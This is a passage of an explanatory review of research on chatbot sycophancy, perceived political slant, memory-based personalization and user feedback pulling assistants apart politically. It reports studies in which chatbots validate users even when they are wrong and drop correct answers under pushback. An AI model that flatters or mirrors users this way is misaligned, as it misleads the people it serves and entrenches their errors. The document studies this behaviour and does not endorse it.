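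If users don't notice that an assistant favours them, a company could tell them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels that do this with 2,610 people, who all discussed a personal conflict with the approving chatbot. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

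The mildest label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels each reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and also reduced trust. This is a small change, considering that a banner above the whole conversation told people what the chatbot might be doing. Still, it suggests that people mean something more by "objective" than "agrees with me", because the chatbot had the same instructions to approve with or without a label.

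Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed perceptions but not influence. People who saw the stronger labels were about as convinced that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. But the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The strongest label reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as it reduced perceived objectivity, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The true effect on feeling in the right could plausibly range from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02. The evidence that the labels didn't change influence is firmer for willingness to make amends, where the strongest label's estimated effect was close to zero.

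These findings concern private disputes, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju that reports a similar result in politics, where warning labels also failed to stop agreeable chatbots from making people overconfident. A notice that an answer "may reflect your past conversations" would be milder than any warning about flattery, so it would probably do little to change how neutral an answer seems when it mirrors the user's views.

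### An assistant that judges claims on their merits

A chatbot instructed to disapprove is a poor substitute for a balanced assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a closer match by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to assess the user's claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while remaining respectful. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no added instructions.

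On survey questions where 50% agreement would be neutral, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the ordinary model 71.7% and the strongly agreeable one 89.5%. The instructions also affected accuracy under pressure. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

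Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss content moderation on social media, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. These policy questions divide Americans less bitterly than abortion or guns. Each participant used one version throughout and rated it on five-point scales. The objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. It also scored lower than the ordinary model for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

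So even an assistant instructed to be fair and polite can lose some of its users' approval. But Naveed and Fain did not ask whether it seemed biased, and a person may find an assistant rude and still think it is neutral. They also changed agreement and tone together, so the lower ratings might reflect a blunter style. If so, a more polite tone could close the gap without the assistant agreeing more with users' politics.

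The ordinary model did as well as both agreeable versions on all three ratings, presumably because its users were already content and more agreement made no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that an assistant needs to mirror partisans' views to keep them happy, at least on topics as mild as these. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. However, users of the objective version became less confident more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model.

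*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model's ordinary agreeableness entrenches people. Participants made a series of choices, some after talking to an ordinary AI model or a more sycophantic version. The researchers compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions and checked whether the AI pushed their final choices further apart or closer together. Although the ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, it moved choices away from people's initial leanings. A model can agree with much of what someone says and still mention a consideration that changes their mind. People did not prefer the more sycophantic version.

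### From obedient chatbots to memory

In most of these experiments, the researchers told a chatbot which side to take. Memory only gives a model some details about the user, which often don't affect its answers, so the resulting shift is much smaller. The Princeton audit implies that memory moves ChatGPT's answers about 3% of the way from balance to the most partisan score on the audit's scale. If the validating chatbots were at the far end of that scale, and if influence is proportional to slant, a conversation in which memory tilts the answers toward the user's politics would make attitudes less than 0.1 percentage points more extreme, compared with 2.68 for the validating chatbots. Both assumptions are crude, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a single conversation to matter much.

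Repetition could make up for some of this, but the experiments covered only one sitting, so they can't show whether small effects accumulate or fade between chats.

If people call a chatbot unbiased when it affirms everything they say, they are unlikely to object when an answer puts a paragraph about factories before one about grocery prices. So it is plausible that mirrored answers seem neutral to the people who get them. But mirroring may not be the reason, since the same people might be just as satisfied with an answer that doesn't lean at all.

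To settle that, researchers would need to compare an answer that leans slightly toward the user's view with a balanced one, but most of these experiments compared strong agreement with strong disagreement. The few results on more neutral assistants are mixed. Naveed and Fain's objective version lost approval, but it may have been blunt as well as balanced. Cheng and colleagues' neutral responses came across as friendly, but they concerned private quarrels. A slight lean might help on a subject like abortion, where a balanced answer could annoy both sides, but perhaps not on single-use plastics, where users may have no complaint about a balanced answer.

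## Ratings of identical answers by both sides

A company has little reason to tailor answers to users' political views if one balanced answer can satisfy both parties. In each of two large American studies, people on opposing sides rated the same answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 people which way the answers leaned, and a Berkeley team asked 7,434 people whether they approved of them.

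### Two answers side by side

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected 180,126 assessments of the answers, an average of 18 per participant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that participants compared the answers head to head, without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants judged whether one answer was more biased than the other, both were biased or neither was, and then which way the bias went. Comparing two answers gives some protection against participants who find everything hostile, because they will find both answers hostile, but the question about direction lacks this protection.

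*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

One question in *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and participants saw the answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and participants rated its answer neutral. They rated a third answer, from Amazon's Nova, as fairly right-slanted.

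The study's ranking of companies is out of date. In spring 2025, participants saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was about four times as strong as in Google's. When the researchers repeated the study with models available by late summer, xAI's Grok ranked furthest left. Newer tests use different methods and produce different rankings. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* covers a Washington Post investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Models from the same company can also differ. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that GPT 5.6 scores furthest left on a political questionnaire, while the older GPT-4o is among the most moderate.

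The researchers also told models to be neutral. Participants, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison reports that the instructed models used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides".

In the later round, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted than to slanted ones, including those slanted toward their own side. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an assistant that echoes their politics. This is evidence that companies don't have to mirror users' politics to please them. The evidence is weaker if the same person judged an answer's slant and its quality, because someone who likes an answer may call it both good and unslanted.

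### The shared part and the partisan part

The hostile media effect alone does not explain why both parties saw a left slant. Under that effect, people on each side think a balanced answer leans towards the other, so Democrats should have reported a Republican slant. Instead, many reported a slant that favoured their own party.

The earlier arithmetic about Anna and Ben helps to explain this. Democrats see an answer of slant *s* as *D* = *s* + *h* and Republicans see it as *R* = *s* − *h*, where negative numbers again favour Democrats. An evaluator who has both groups' average ratings can work backwards:

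- shared part: *s* = (*D* + *R*) / 2
- partisan part: *h* = (*D* − *R*) / 2

Suppose Republicans rate an answer at −0.25 and Democrats rate it at −0.05. The shared part is −0.15 and the partisan part is 0.10. Both groups see a left slant because the shared part is larger than the partisan part. If the shared part were only −0.02, Republicans would rate the answer at −0.12 and Democrats at +0.08, and each side would think it favoured the other. The same amount of misperception can produce either the original hostile media effect or the relative one, depending on how slanted the text is.

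The experiment with Trump headlines fits this account. Under the algorithm's byline, the shared part of the ratings ranged from −2.5 for hostile headlines to 1.1 for friendly ones. The partisan part changed little, from 0.54 for hostile headlines to 0.44 for neutral ones and 0.39 for friendly ones. So agreement on the direction of a slant doesn't mean that partisans perceive it accurately. In Hall's later round, Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats in every major model, while Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five.

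The split assumes that both sides misjudge by the same amount. If Democrats were accurate and only Republicans exaggerated, the true slant in the first example would be −0.05 rather than −0.15. Independents' ratings can help test this assumption, since they should fall midway between the two parties' ratings if the errors are equal, but independents may also lean to one side.

Agreement between the parties' ratings is not the same as actual balance. Participants from both parties may expect AI to lean left and read its answers that way. This general expectation can't explain why they rated some anonymous models close to neutral and others well to the left, but it could shift all the ratings by the same amount. People can also agree on a mistake, and Harrison quotes Hall's warning that an answer people see as neutral may not be factually correct.

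The neutrality instruction changed Republicans' ratings more than Democrats'. If it had removed only shared slant, both would have changed equally, so it must also have narrowed the gap between the parties. For example, if Republicans' ratings went from −0.25 to −0.10 and Democrats' from −0.05 to −0.02, the partisan part would fall from 0.10 to 0.04. A company may therefore be able to reduce hostile perceptions by changing the answer everyone gets, without mirroring anyone's politics.

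### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured approval rather than the direction of slant. It defines a neutral answer to a contested question as one that wins as much approval as possible while winning it equally from both sides. This definition is open to argument, but anyone with a survey budget can test it.

The definition has two steps. The first discards any answer that does worse than some other answer with one side and no better with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, where nobody can please one side more without pleasing the other less. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

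maximum equal approval = arg min |*a*₁(*x*, *y*) − *a*₂(*x*, *y*)|, over all *y* in *P*(*x*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, *P*(*x*) is the frontier, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two sides' average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. "Arg min" means the answer with the smallest gap.

Suppose Ben's side and Anna's side rate four answers about tariffs. The case for tariffs gets 0.75 from Ben's side and 0.47 from Anna's, and the case against gets 0.47 and 0.75. An answer that gives both cases gets 0.68 and 0.66, and a refusal gets 0.40 from each. Both sides rate the refusal equally, but they both prefer the answer that gives both cases, so the refusal is not on the frontier. Of the other three, the answer that gives both cases has the smallest gap between ratings, at 0.02, and is the point of maximum equal approval.

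Stray and colleagues applied the definition to 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took ten questions on each, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded in favor of either side. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph of equal length between a brief opening and close. Every answer had a limit of 150 words.

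Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", with "strongly disagree" counting as 0 and "strongly agree" as 1. Participants were assigned to a side on each issue by their stated position, so a Republican who wanted stricter gun laws counted as liberal on guns.

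| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
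| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |

Grok's ordinary answers show why equal scores are not enough. Liberals and conservatives gave them almost the same average rating, but both sides preferred the balanced answer by a clear margin. The averages also hide leans in opposite directions, since Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. When Stray and colleagues measured imbalance in two other ways, the balanced answer still came first on 12 of the 20 issues.

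### What a balanced answer costs

Readers on each side gave a balanced answer 0.06 points less approval than one that argued their own side, a difference of about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. They gave it about 0.2 points more approval than an answer that argued the opposing side. Balance is therefore clearly the better choice for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer. An assistant that knows each user's position could gain the extra 0.06 points on both sides by agreeing with each user, and Stray and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of how tempting users would find such a model.

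The effect of balance on approval varies by issue. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when they got the balanced answer rather than their own side's case, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who saw a balanced answer on school vouchers complained that "there are not two sides of this coin".

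That complaint resembles the "different standards" explanation of the hostile media effect, in which partisans think their opponents' arguments don't deserve the space. Experiments on news about genetically modified foods suggested instead that partisans misclassify ambiguous passages. The balanced answers may have made this less likely by putting each side's case in its own paragraph. If so, only removing the other side's case would satisfy the angriest readers on abortion, and rewording the answers would do little.

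The two sides approved almost equally of the balanced answer, which gave them equal space, but both may still have seen hostility in it. If both marked it down by the same amount for seeming hostile, their scores would still match. The written comments suggest, however, that strong complaints were rare. Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers they read, and 45% of the comments on those described the answer as one-sided. This implies that about 2% of readings led to both a very low rating and a complaint of one-sidedness.

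### One-sided answers that seem fair

Fairness ratings changed even less than approval. When participants got the balanced answer, which gave both sides equal space, their agreement with "This AI response is fair" was on average at most 2% lower than when they got one that argued only for their side. They therefore considered the one-sided answer at least as fair as the balanced one.

Stray and colleagues calculated this figure the same way as the loss of approval, by comparing the average ratings of people on the same side who had read different answers. No participant saw both a one-sided and a balanced answer to the same question, so someone who read only the case for gun control had no second answer showing what the first left out. People who ask an assistant a question at home are in the same situation.

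The figure suggests that a company would seem almost no fairer by taking each user's side, because a balanced answer seems about as fair. It also suggests that a company that does take each user's side will not learn from fairness ratings that its answers are slanted.

The survey's statement about bias can't fill this gap. Participants rated "This AI response is biased against my view", and Stray and colleagues reverse-coded the ratings so that disagreement counted as approval. This statement correlated least with the others, which they attribute to the extra effort of answering reversed questions. They also used the statement to check whether participants were paying attention.

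A greater limitation is that the statement covers only bias against the reader's view. Ben can see that an answer is heavily slanted in favour of tariffs and still truthfully deny that it is biased against his view. According to the appendix, each side gave its highest ratings to its own side's case on this statement as well as the others. Readers therefore reported the least bias against their view in the answers that argued only for it, which would be expected whether or not they noticed the slant. None of the seven statements covered bias in favour of the reader's side.

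The comments offer some indirect evidence. Stray and colleagues used a model to sort the reasons people gave for liking an answer. When people liked a one-sided answer, 14% of comments praised its balance and 36% praised its agreement with their views. When they liked a balanced answer, 66% praised balance and 10% praised agreement. Since readers who liked a one-sided answer seldom praised its balance, many of them may have called it fair because they thought it was right. But readers who didn't praise balance may still not have noticed the slant, so the comments can't show how many missed it.

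### AI judges as stand-ins for readers

Surveys of this size are expensive, so most audits use AI judges to score slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested whether models could predict how their participants would see an answer, and the models did poorly. Grimmer told Fox Business that the models could write answers that people saw as more neutral but couldn't assess bias as the participants did.

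Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found a more specific error. They took ten opinion headlines from the liberal outlet MSNBC that conservatives especially distrusted, and had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotional words with milder ones. For example, Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism". 176 Republicans read each headline in either its original or its milder version. Six models then took the same survey as simulated Republicans, who were each given the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real participant.

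The milder words made no significant difference to the real Republicans, whose ratings of anti-conservative bias fell by 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 6 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.04). An AI judge would still have approved the rewrite, because the simulated Republicans' ratings fell by 0.24 to 0.44 points, depending on the model, and all six models also predicted gains in trust that did not occur.

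A separate group of 100 Republicans did detect the difference when they saw both versions of each headline side by side. They rated the milder versions less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Readers may therefore notice slants in side-by-side tests that they would miss in ordinary use. This matters for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's results, because their participants always had a second answer for comparison and real users rarely do.

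In a second experiment, Feroz and Kunst had the model reframe the headlines instead of just swapping words. The model kept the facts but attributed accusations to critics, hedged claims and, as instructed, adopted "a conservative communication style". This time, real conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the changes, although three of the six models had predicted that they would. All six models also predicted the strongest effects among people with a strong political identity, but real readers did not show this pattern.

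Reframing the headlines, a mild form of leaning towards the reader, worked, while softening the vocabulary did not. ChatGPT's memory also seems to work through emphasis rather than tone, so its effects could be closer to those of the reframed headlines than to those of the word swaps. However, the experiment reduced a slant against conservatives, and adding a slight slant in their favour to an already balanced text might not have the same effect.

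These failures don't invalidate the audits that used AI judges, because a judge can consistently assess whether an answer gives more space to one party without knowing what readers will notice. But such a judge gives one score for everybody. At best, that score tracks the perceptions Democrats and Republicans share, and it can't show how far they would disagree about the answer. Simulated partisans are meant to estimate that disagreement, but Feroz and Kunst's results show how misleading the simulations can be. The newest model they tested was GPT-5. Later models may predict people's ratings better, but an evaluator would have to check the predictions against real ratings before relying on them.

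### Answers written for nobody in particular

The models in both large studies had no information about the people who would rate their answers. Hall leaves the effects of personalization to future research, but he and his colleagues warned Fox Business of "a real danger" that personalization will create echo chambers, especially if models learn to give users what they like.

The Reddit questions in the Berkeley study sometimes revealed the asker's politics, and a model might have adjusted its ordinary answer to suit. But other people rated the replies, so a conservative could be rating a reply to a liberal's angry question. Raters approved less of replies to charged questions than of replies to neutral ones. Someone who had asked the charged question might have liked the reply better.

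Splitting ratings into a shared part and a partisan part works only when both sides rate the same answers. If the assistant personalizes a balanced answer by moving it *m* points towards each user, the shared part is zero and the partisan part is *h* − *m*, where *h* is the size of users' hostile perceptions. When *m* equals *h*, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the assistant was neutral and that its users had no hostile perceptions.

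The approval scores still give a rough estimate of how much mirroring could raise approval. Even a fully one-sided answer scored only 0.06 points higher than a balanced one. Memory moves ChatGPT's answers about 3% of the way to the most partisan score, which would probably raise approval by a few thousandths of a point, far too little for a user to notice. The closest example of a moderate lean in the data is GPT-5.4's ordinary answer, which liberals rated at 0.72, between their ratings of the balanced answer and their own side's case. That answer was also structured differently from the balanced one, so the lean may not explain the whole difference in ratings.

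A wrong guess about the user's side lowers approval more than a right guess raises it. An answer that argued the opposing side scored about 0.21 points below the balanced one. An assistant that always argued the side it believed the user held would therefore have to be right about 78% of the time to match the approval of a balanced answer. If its answers leaned only slightly, the gain and the loss would probably be closer in size, and it might need to be right only a little more than half the time. An assistant that knew a user's party could still guess wrong on a particular issue, since most participants in the Berkeley study took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others.

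## Choice and reputation: which assistants partisans trust

The Americans who rated identical answers for the two large studies didn't know which model had written them. In everyday use, people see the product's name first, and some have heard about its maker's politics. Mirroring a user's politics changes an answer's content but not the name above it. Ben might distrust even an answer that leans his way because he associates the company with Democrats, just as partisans saw bias in neutral reports from the opposing side's news channel.

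### A warning before the conversation

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured how much less persuasive an assistant becomes when it has a reputation for bias. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation about one such belief with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

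Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The last group read the same warning along with true details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and they saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw him with Trump at the White House.

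Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the stronger version with Altman. The training-data warning therefore cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23%, and the Altman warning cut it by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% after the Altman warning. The general warning made almost no difference, which suggests that people reacted to the idea that ChatGPT was against their party rather than to the idea that AI makes mistakes.

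In the transcripts, people who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that suspicion did not make them stop paying attention. An AI judge that compared transcripts in pairs also found little sign that they were more dismissive. Some of the 28% may therefore come from the conversation itself, because a model with only three replies has less room to make its own case when it must also answer objections.

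Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept almost three quarters of its influence. But it argued against every participant, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a distrusted assistant agrees with them. Ben would have less reason to argue with an answer that mirrored his views, and the company's reputation might matter less to him.

### Fact-checkers with a known lean

A visible political lean doesn't always weaken an assistant. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT 5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles, while the other did the same for the right. Participants saw a list of each chatbot's typical sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

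In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots to check political headlines. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, people's trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when a chatbot correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78. The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference. The main exception was true headlines that suited the other side, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. People also followed wrong verdicts, and their trust in true headlines fell by 0.96 points when a chatbot called them false.

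Another 293 people chose which chatbot to use. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. People can evidently prefer an assistant that shares their politics and still learn from one that doesn't.

The contrast with the 28% reduction probably reflects what was at stake for participants. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT might be biased against their side, then had it argue against a belief they held. Participants in the study by He and colleagues only saw a list of outlets, and the chatbot gave a verdict, with citations, on a headline they may have had no firm opinion about.

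### Paid to be accurate

Partisans also choose differently among real products. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) summarize an experiment that five of the six had reported earlier in a working paper, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. In the experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some saw the brand names and others saw neutral labels.

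Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid for accuracy. The payment didn't remove the gap, but it may not have caused the increase, because the order of the tasks could also explain it.

Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among four at random. The simulation values that Törnberg and colleagues derive from this experiment imply that about 77% returned when they saw brand names and about 65% when they saw neutral labels. Brand names seem to strengthen loyalty, but people also return to models whose answers they liked. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that a repeat choice may reflect habit, perceived quality or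 politics.

Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, cited by He and colleagues, suggests similar sorting outside the laboratory. In it, Republican users of X tended to ask Grok to check facts rather than Perplexity, a rival assistant also on the platform.

### Reputation in the polls

Attitudes to chatbots in general differ little by party. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats said they weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote. The parties differ more about particular companies. In the annual reputation ranking by Axios and the polling firm Harris, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap grew to 12 points by 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th among the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

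These Harris Poll scores measure companies' reputations on six dimensions, not perceived bias. Harris attributes Democrats' growing scepticism to worries about jobs, the economy and concentrated power. A Republican can admire OpenAI as a business and still think its chatbot favours Democrats. Among participants who saw no warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call ChatGPT biased against their party, although most participants had no strong opinion about its politics. They answered after three rounds of argument with ChatGPT, which may have influenced their answers.

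Many voters know too little about AI companies to dislike them. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) found in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* that 74% of registered voters had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, which makes Grok. Some people may know the chatbot but not the company. Anthropic was 20 points better known among Democrats than among Republicans. Harris takes ratings only from people familiar with a company, so its 1-point gap for Anthropic leaves out many Republicans who might form an opinion later.

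### Chatbots made for one side

Partisans who choose an assistant by reputation may not get the politics they expect. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI, but American raters judged its 2025 answers the most left-leaning of the major models. In 2026, however, it usually picked Republicans when forced to name midterm candidates. A product's measured politics can differ considerably between versions and tests.

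Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots, including two from conservative social media companies, on two political quizzes. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but when the researchers asked each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5% of them. Truth Social's Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, so a user who judged it by its citations would think it was conservative, but it scored on the left in both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity's technology, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources.

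Grok scored further right on one quiz than it had in an earlier test, but the other quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". In a later Washington Post investigation covered by The Decoder, both Grok and Arya usually leaned left. Brookings warns that openly partisan chatbots could divide people's sources of information along party lines. For now, the chatbots' political labels may divide users more than their answers do.

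### How users' feedback could pull models apart

Törnberg and colleagues describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which a divided audience could make assistants' answers diverge. Companies refine their models with feedback from people. If Democrats gather at one assistant and Republicans at another, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, each model will move towards its audience. The difference then attracts more users from the same side, whose feedback moves the model further.

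They tested the training step on open-weight models. For each of 500 questions from Pew surveys on which the parties differ, a model generated eight candidate answers. Each of 50 synthetic users then marked the answer most popular with their party as best and the least popular as worst. One copy of the model learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and a second learned from the reverse. The training made preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Both copies then answered 160 new questions with no information about the user.

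The two copies chose different answers to 12% to 41% of these questions, depending on the model. In all 15 runs, the copy trained mainly on Democrats' feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. For one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the political difference extended to subjects left out of the training, but this pattern was less consistent for the other two models.

The 90/10 split is deliberately extreme. In a market with two assistants and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, it would mean an 80-point gap between the parties' choices. The 19.9-point gap from the choice experiment would produce audiences of about 60/40. Unlike real partisans, the synthetic users also never disagreed with others in their party about the best answer. With gentler training, the copies diverged on only 3% to 4% of questions in the two models tested.

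Some of the divergence is also random, but the main experiment couldn't measure how much because it had no pair of copies trained on the same mix of users. In a side experiment with a smaller model, divergence fell from 31.9% to 3.8% as the researchers replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population. Both copies were then learning from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of the random divergence for that model. The experiment had only one run per condition, but it suggests that pooling feedback largely prevents the split. A company can easily pool feedback from its own users, but if they are mostly Republicans, it would need data from elsewhere, and rival companies have little incentive to share theirs.

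### What the simulation adds

No experiment has followed real users and models through repeated rounds of choice and training, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated them with 5,000 users and four models. Positions run from −1 (left) to +1 (right). After each round, a model at position *z* whose audience gives feedback averaging *f* moves to:

*z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

Here *η* is how strongly the model responds to its audience, and *λ* is the strength of the pull back towards the centre. In the main simulation, *η* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.01.

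Suppose a model starts at 0 with an audience of 60% Republicans and 40% Democrats. Republicans' views centre on +0.4 and Democrats' on −0.4, so *f* is 0.08 and the model moves to 0.004. If the audience never changed, the model would settle at about 0.067. But as the model moves right, it attracts more Republicans, which raises *f* and moves the model further right. With a 90/10 audience, it would settle at about 0.27.

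In the main simulation, small initial differences between models grew, and models that began slightly to one side usually stayed on that side. Shuffling the feedback among the models largely stopped this, even though users still chose by politics. With other settings, the initial differences shrank. The choice experiment is compatible with both outcomes, because it doesn't show how much people thought the models differed. The main simulation also assumes that users care about political fit nearly as much as is plausible.

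The evidence is therefore strongest for the start of the spiral. People chose among real systems partly by party, and models changed in response to feedback from invented users. But Törnberg and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the resulting differences and choose accordingly. In the study by He and colleagues, participants did choose by politics, but only after seeing lists of sources. Törnberg and colleagues also note that companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so outsiders cannot tell how closely commercial training resembles the experiment.

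### One assistant for everyone, or one for each side

A company could also serve both parties with a single model that adapts to each user. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each example stating the user's party. They then checked how often changing the party in the prompt changed a model's answer.

| Model | Different answers from two copies trained on opposing audiences | Different answers from one copy told the user's party |
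|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3–4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Varied with the prompt format |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 19–24% |

Mistral showed the smallest difference between copies and the largest difference between users of one copy, while Qwen showed the reverse. This suggests a trade-off in which personalization within one assistant gives people less reason to sort themselves between assistants. But the personalization test had only one run per model and no users who could switch, so it can't show whether personalization would keep anyone from leaving. Reputation may also limit the effect, since a Republican who avoids ChatGPT because of its name never sees how it would adapt to him.

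If the trade-off is real, the political differences would remain but be harder to see. When Ben uses Grok and Anna uses Claude, each can guess why their answers about tariffs differ, and a researcher can compare the two products from fresh accounts. When both use ChatGPT, they may assume they are reading the same thing. The Center for Information Technology Policy's audit of real accounts suggests that the difference inside ChatGPT is small so far.

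Andrew Hall, who worked on one of the rating studies, sees an advantage in assistants that differ openly in their politics. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business that when people can choose among models, no single company seems to dictate values to everyone and "you feel less coerced". He also doubts that an AI that only tells people what they already believe is good for them. Personalization could produce such an AI even for people who didn't choose an assistant for its politics, and could bring it still closer to the views of those who did.

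## What counts as neutral, and what companies and governments test

People use the word "neutrality" for several standards, and an assistant can meet one while failing another. An assistant that gives Ben and Anna different answers about tariffs may be doing something wrong under one standard but not under another. AI companies test their models against some of these standards, and the US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies.

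### One question, five standards

Suppose Ben and Anna both ask, "Should the United States keep the tariffs?" The simplest standard is that they get the same answer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this uniform neutrality and write it as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

Here *M* is the system, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the user, such as Ben's memory and Anna's. The standard limits how much the answers differ but not how far they lean politically, so an assistant that told everyone to keep the tariffs would meet it.

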